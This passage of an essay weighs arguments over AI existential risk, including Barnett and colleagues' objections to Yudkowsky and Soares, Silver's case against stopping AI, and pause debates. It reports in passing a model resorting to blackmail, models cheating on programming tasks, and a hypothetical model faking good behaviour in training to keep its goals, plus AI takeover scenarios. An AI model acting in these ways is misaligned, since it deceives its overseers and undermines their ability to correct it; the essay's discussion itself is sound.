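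Barnett and colleagues first challenge the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as a model resorting to blackmail, a chatbot praising Hitler and models cheating on programming tasks. They argue that this bad behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it counts against alien motives. They also complain that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences can't be tested. They compare the suspicion that friendly AIs are hiding something to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

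Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution selected people for having children, but people came to want ice cream and many other things it did not select for, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to have a similar result. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child learning from its surroundings, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

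Their last objection is to the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after, and say that safety methods must work the first time once it can. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They compare AIs at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. These AIs could resist control in some situations but not others, and developers could find and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

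None of this depends on AI stalling at level 8, so Mowshowitz's thesis doesn't explain their optimism. They are much closer to the optimist in the table than to the sceptic.

### How good the optimists' case is

The best reply is that people can correct only the faults that appear while correction is still possible. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. For instance, a model might learn to behave well in training to keep its goals. If a person can think of that strategy, a superhuman model could too. A long intermediate period then helps only if weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones.

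The cookie comparison is weak for a related reason. Developers repeatedly train chatbots to seem friendly, but nobody trained the colleague that way to seem generous, so friendliness is less informative in a chatbot than in a colleague. It is still some evidence, and it should count for more if AIs behave well in a wider variety of situations.

Other commenters on the Forum copy questioned whether the word "alien" matters. One argued that a single human with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous, simply because that person would want different things from everyone else. Another disputed the contrast with evolution, arguing that developers can adjust every parameter, but do so with a simple rule and a rough measure of success, without knowing what each parameter should be. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "granular control". The essay has a stronger case that training closely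 shapes behaviour in situations like those in the training data, but it is harder to know how far the effect extends to new situations.

The complaint about testability also applies to Barnett and colleagues' own prediction that gradual correction will keep working as AI grows more powerful than people, which nobody can test yet. The essay weakens the claim that doom is nearly certain, which is its stated target. But it doesn't give a probability, and a reader could accept all three objections and still put the risk at 10 percent.

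It also leaves out the danger that worries Mowshowitz most, which remains even if AIs get the motives their developers intended. If everyone has a capable AI that does what its owner wants, companies and countries that hand their decisions to AIs will outcompete those that don't, so people may gradually give up control.

Part of the disagreement is about capability. The size of the gap between "before" and "after" depends on how fast AI improves, but the scale measures only how far it gets. One commenter on the Forum copy put at below 0.001 percent the chance that any single person or AI would gain more power than everyone else combined within ten years. Another replied that early humans had long been smarter than other animals before a further jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc worldwide.

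Erdil himself has since treated speed as the central issue. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario. Erdil said their biggest disagreement was probably over a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI research so much that progress accelerates without more computing power. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent.

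If Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed about the danger, the gap between their forecasts alone would make Kokotajlo's risk estimate for those years at least two and a half times Erdil's. Any further difference has to come from what they think such AIs would do. Patel calls this another important crux, including how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. The forecasts matter less over a longer period. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so both men would presumably give powerful AI a high probability by 2060 and disagree mainly about how it would behave.

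Mowshowitz's thesis applies best to people who think AI is overrated and to forecasts about the next few years, but it applies poorly to the founders of Mechanize.

### AI's place on the scale in late 2026

AI has not reached 10 on the Technological Richter Scale. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* sets three conditions for "Richter 10.0 AI": systems that can do nearly anything people can, including work that needs judgement and taste; robots that come close to the same standard in physical tasks; and major advances in materials and manufacturing. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. Erdil told Patel that he expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

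But AI has also advanced past the point where it stalled in Mowshowitz's disappointing future. If GPT-6 counts as a substantial advance on the models he had in mind in 2024, his rule puts AI at least in the 9s. That rating is a judgement about where the technology will lead. Its effects so far would rate lower, because new inventions take years to change daily life.

Several forecasters now expect the rest to come quickly. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*,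 summarises Christiano as saying that pressing ahead at full speed carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. Silver's chart gave the same odds for level 10, so Christiano does not think a 10 means certain doom either.

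## Existential risk and whether to keep building AI

The probability of disaster doesn't settle what to do about AI, because giving it up would also have drawbacks. As Mowshowitz summarises Silver's view in *On the Edge*, the existential risk is obviously real and important if AI keeps advancing, but society would lose too much by simply stopping now. Mowshowitz calls this view "incomplete but eminently reasonable".

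### Silver's argument in 2024

Silver is not a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but he writes that "to dismiss these concerns is ignorant" (quoted in Fortune China, 2024). He thinks people who dismiss them overlook both the scientific consensus and humanity's long record of pushing technology as far as it will go.

Besides Yudkowsky, Alexander and Habryka, he drew on Altman, on the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and on Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee well known on Twitter. With the reasons he gave 80,000 Hours, his argument runs roughly as follows:

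1. If AI keeps advancing, there is a real chance that it causes a catastrophe.
2. AI could also be one of the most important technologies ever, and the poor have the most to gain from it.
3. Without it, the world may face slow growth and ageing populations while much of it is still poor.
4. A society that carries on for now can still decide to stop later.
5. So it should not give up AI now.

Wiblin put Silver's estimate of the existential risk from AI at 2 to 20 percent. As Wiblin remembered the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experienced general forecasters gave AI about a 0.2 percent chance of causing doom, and AI experts about 2 percent. Silver mostly trusts the experts on this, because he thinks they know both the subject and the usual forecasting biases. Wiblin objected that some people may have become AI experts because they already feared AI. Silver agreed this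 could be a problem, but mentioned a survey by the researcher Katja Grace that also includes engineers who don't work on safety. He remembered medians of up to 5 or 10 percent.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Silver told 80,000 Hours that some people's p(doom) includes futures in which everyone survives, but AIs and a few chief executives hold 90 percent of the decision-making power. He worries about that quite a bit too. He also worries about a milder dystopia, in which companies use AI to charge each customer the most they would pay for a flight.

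### The cost of stopping

Silver thinks it would be selfish of people in rich countries to stop AI for decades. He told 80,000 Hours that France and the Nordic countries may be choosing to preserve their comfortable societies. If every country lived as well as Norway, he might accept that choice and concentrate on making human wellbeing last, for instance through nuclear disarmament and defences against asteroids. But most of the world is far from that standard. He added that world economic growth peaked around the 1970s, and that falling birth rates could leave too few workers to support the old.

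Wiblin liked the argument. He expects the benefits of AI to reach almost everyone eventually, whereas critics often assume that Silicon Valley builds it to enrich itself. Someone in poverty can gain far more than someone whose life is already very good and can improve only so much.

This is a good argument against abandoning AI for ever. Permanent stagnation could even count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. But it is a weaker argument for building the most powerful AI possible. Norway became rich without advanced AI, so poor countries could still grow a great deal if research on the most capable models stopped. Some of AI's benefits also don't require superintelligence. One of Silver's own examples is a driverless Waymo taxi that impressed him in San Francisco. An AI in the 8s on the Technological Richter Scale might do a lot to reduce stagnation without the dangers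 of a 10.

The charge of selfishness also applies to people who want to go faster. Wiblin pointed out that American voters, some Chinese officials and perhaps a few British voters can influence how much risk the world takes, while Nigerians have practically no say. Nigerians have more to gain than Californians, but a catastrophe would kill them too. Silver mentioned an idea he had left out of the book, the entrepreneur Emmett Shear's suggestion that randomly chosen citizens deliberate on such questions, like a jury.

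Mowshowitz complains that Silver spends "a bunch of time" on stagnation but cuts short the arguments about existential risk, which he does nowhere else in the book. Mowshowitz partly excuses this because the book is already long and the subject needs a lot of background. But a reader who gets only an outline of how AI could go wrong can't easily judge whether the risk is closer to 2 percent or 20 percent, or whether waiting would reduce it.

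### Altman and the history of OpenAI

Mowshowitz was also disappointed that Silver's history of OpenAI essentially follows Altman's "party line". He doesn't specify in "The Fundamentals" which events he means. The most disputed event in that history is the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in November 2023, after which he returned within days.

Some people called the firing an "EA coup". Silver told 80,000 Hours that this was probably somewhat wrong and that the real reasons were more banal, such as a lack of transparency and internal struggles. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published a detailed account at the time, which the software developer Simon Willison thought strongly supported another explanation, a deep disagreement over whether to bring products to market quickly or proceed cautiously (Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*).

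Two later books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, emphasize Altman's conduct more. According to Transformer's review of both, Hagey describes how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was terrified that Altman would find out about conversations with the board. The board acted on employees' concerns and on "numerous instances of Altman lying directly to board members". Hao corroborates nearly all of this and writes that Altman had manipulated and lied to many people over the years.

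Silver was partly right about the firing. He identified the lack of transparency, although "banal" is a mild word for what Hagey and Hao describe. His trust in Altman looks more doubtful. Silver told 80,000 Hours that Altman's posts were a little too candid for the head of such a large company, and that this made him trust Altman more. When they spoke in mid-2022, Altman acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm to civilisation, but thought the risk was worth taking because AI would also end global poverty and lengthen lives. Silver didn't think Altman would bet the world on an even chance, though one of his sources thought Altman might do so at odds of 90 to 10.

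Wiblin relied on the same candour to distinguish Altman from Bankman-Fried, who hid his bets from FTX's customers. Altman has said openly that AI could kill everyone, which gives governments a chance to intervene. Everyone also stands to gain if Altman's bet succeeds, whereas FTX's customers did not stand to gain from Bankman-Fried's.

But a person can be frank about AI in public and still deceive his own directors. The board could remove Altman, but it needed accurate information from him to decide when to do so. This matters for Silver's argument because a society that keeps building AI now and plans to stop later has to learn in time that it should stop, and much of that information will come from the labs. Silver saw part of this problem. According to Fortune China, he asks readers to imagine someone who failed as badly as Bankman-Fried in charge of a technology that could alter civilisation.

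Silver doesn't think everything depends on Altman, because the engineers who build the models also have power: they could leave. But he told 80,000 Hours that with so few companies in the race, one leader's choices probably matter more than they would in open competition. That makes it harder for the leader of a big lab to argue that someone else would build the same thing anyway.

### Delay as a third option

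Silver's premises count against a permanent stop, but they don't show that the labs should continue at full speed rather than slow down or wait. Wiblin, summarising the book on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that short pauses might be reasonable, and Silver didn't dispute this.

Silver explained his position with a hypothetical button that would stop AI development permanently. He stressed that society would get another chance to press it in ten years, with better information, and so had less reason to press it today. He thought language models were progressing fairly slowly at the time and that a sudden leap to superhuman AI had become less likely, though he tried not to rely too much on that intuition.

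The reasoning works only if the second chance is real. If AI that people can't shut down might arrive within the ten years, continuing to build AI could be the irreversible choice, and a pause would keep more options open.

Wiblin asked how much delay people would accept to reduce the risk of doom from 20 percent to 15 percent. The table compares the three options using his two percentages, and all the other numbers are invented for illustration. A year without advanced AI is worth 1, a year with beneficial AI is worth 3, and every year after a catastrophe is worth 0.

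| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value over 50 years | Expected value over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 0.80 × 150 = 120 | 0.80 × 1,500 = 1,200 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 15% | 10 + 0.85 × 120 = 112 | 10 + 0.85 × 1,470 = 1,259.5 |
| Never build | 0% | 50 | 500 |

Never building is the worst choice in both columns, which supports Silver's objection to a permanent stop. Over a 50-year horizon, building now is slightly better than waiting, but waiting is better over 500 years, and the two are equal at about 103 years. People who care mainly about those alive today therefore have more reason to hurry than people who give future generations much weight.

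Silver's point about poverty is also an argument against delaying AI. If beneficial AI made a poor person's year worth 10 instead of 3, building it now would be worth 400 over 50 years, while waiting would be worth 350.

The result changes if the risk is higher. Suppose building now carries a 50 percent risk, the figure Christiano gives for pressing ahead at full speed. With the original values, building now is worth 75 over 50 years. A ten-year wait that reduced the risk only to 45 percent would be worth 76, because it guarantees ten good years and slightly improves the odds afterwards. These sums ignore any extra caution about extinction, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

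If a delay didn't reduce the risk, building now would be better whether that risk was 20 or 50 percent. A delay could even increase the risk if only the careful companies stopped. How people use the time matters more than how many years they get. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause to last until alignment and security are in a much better state, so its length would depend on results.

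Whether anyone could arrange such a pause is a separate question from whether it would do more good than harm. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* thought there might in theory be a middle path between racing ahead and never building human-level AI, but saw no practical way to achieve it. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends in a paper on American strategy that the US spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify possible agreements and on ways to see how much computing power others have. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, so it isn't proposing a pause, but the same tools would make one easier to enforce.

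The politics have also changed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. In his weekly post *AI #185*, Mowshowitz wrote that the idea that such a ban might pass was suddenly "not so crazy". An American law would cover several of the leading labs, but it wouldn't bind China.

### What Silver and Mowshowitz think now

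Silver still expected fairly slow progress a year after the book came out. In his 2025 conversation with Cowen, excerpted in New Savanna (2025), he said AI's progress over the past year was at about the 40th percentile of his expectations. He stood by his forecast that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Cowen expected it to take one or two.

On 24 November 2026, Silver (2026) shared an excerpt from his newsletter *AI is moving way too fast*. He called the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seemed insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward recursive superintelligence (AI that keeps improving itself) without a confident plan to control it, "let alone align it with broader human interests".

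In those two sentences Silver neither repeats nor withdraws his argument about stagnation. He could hold both views, since objecting to a race is different from wanting to abandon AI. But the new view is hard to reconcile with his earlier assumption that there was plenty of time. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that in early November Anthropic warned prospective investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Days later, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If AI may soon transform the research that produces it, Silver can't count on another chance to press the button in ten years.

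Mowshowitz had already taken a firmer position in 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions. Mowshowitz (2025) took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence unless they could first make a strong case that it was wise. He added that the statement's loudest opponents didn't expect superintelligence for years, so on their own forecasts a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

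This is a clever reply to people who expect slow progress, and it avoids much of Silver's worry about stagnation, because companies could keep improving ordinary AI. But the rule would be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide in advance which training runs might lead to superintelligence, and a cautious regulator could block useful systems by mistake. Opponents might also fear that a ban would outlast the reasons for it.

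By late 2026, slowing down AI development was commonly called "pacing the frontier". Smith (2026), an economics blogger, reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and whether to slow down to prevent that. He doubts that this is the right debate. Mowshowitz takes the possibility seriously but is not certain of it. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. A week later, in *AI #196* (2026), he was thankful that humanity was not dead yet, "nor do we yet seem doomed".

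Mowshowitz's latest objection goes further than Silver's. In *AI #197* (3 December 2026), he argues that people lack a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what its developers intended. He opposes handing the future over to AI, but he expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists and thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way. If nobody can find a good plan for this favourable case, he writes, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence. A convincing method of controlling and aligning AI would answer most of what Silver said in November, but Mowshowitz would still want to know how people would stay in charge.
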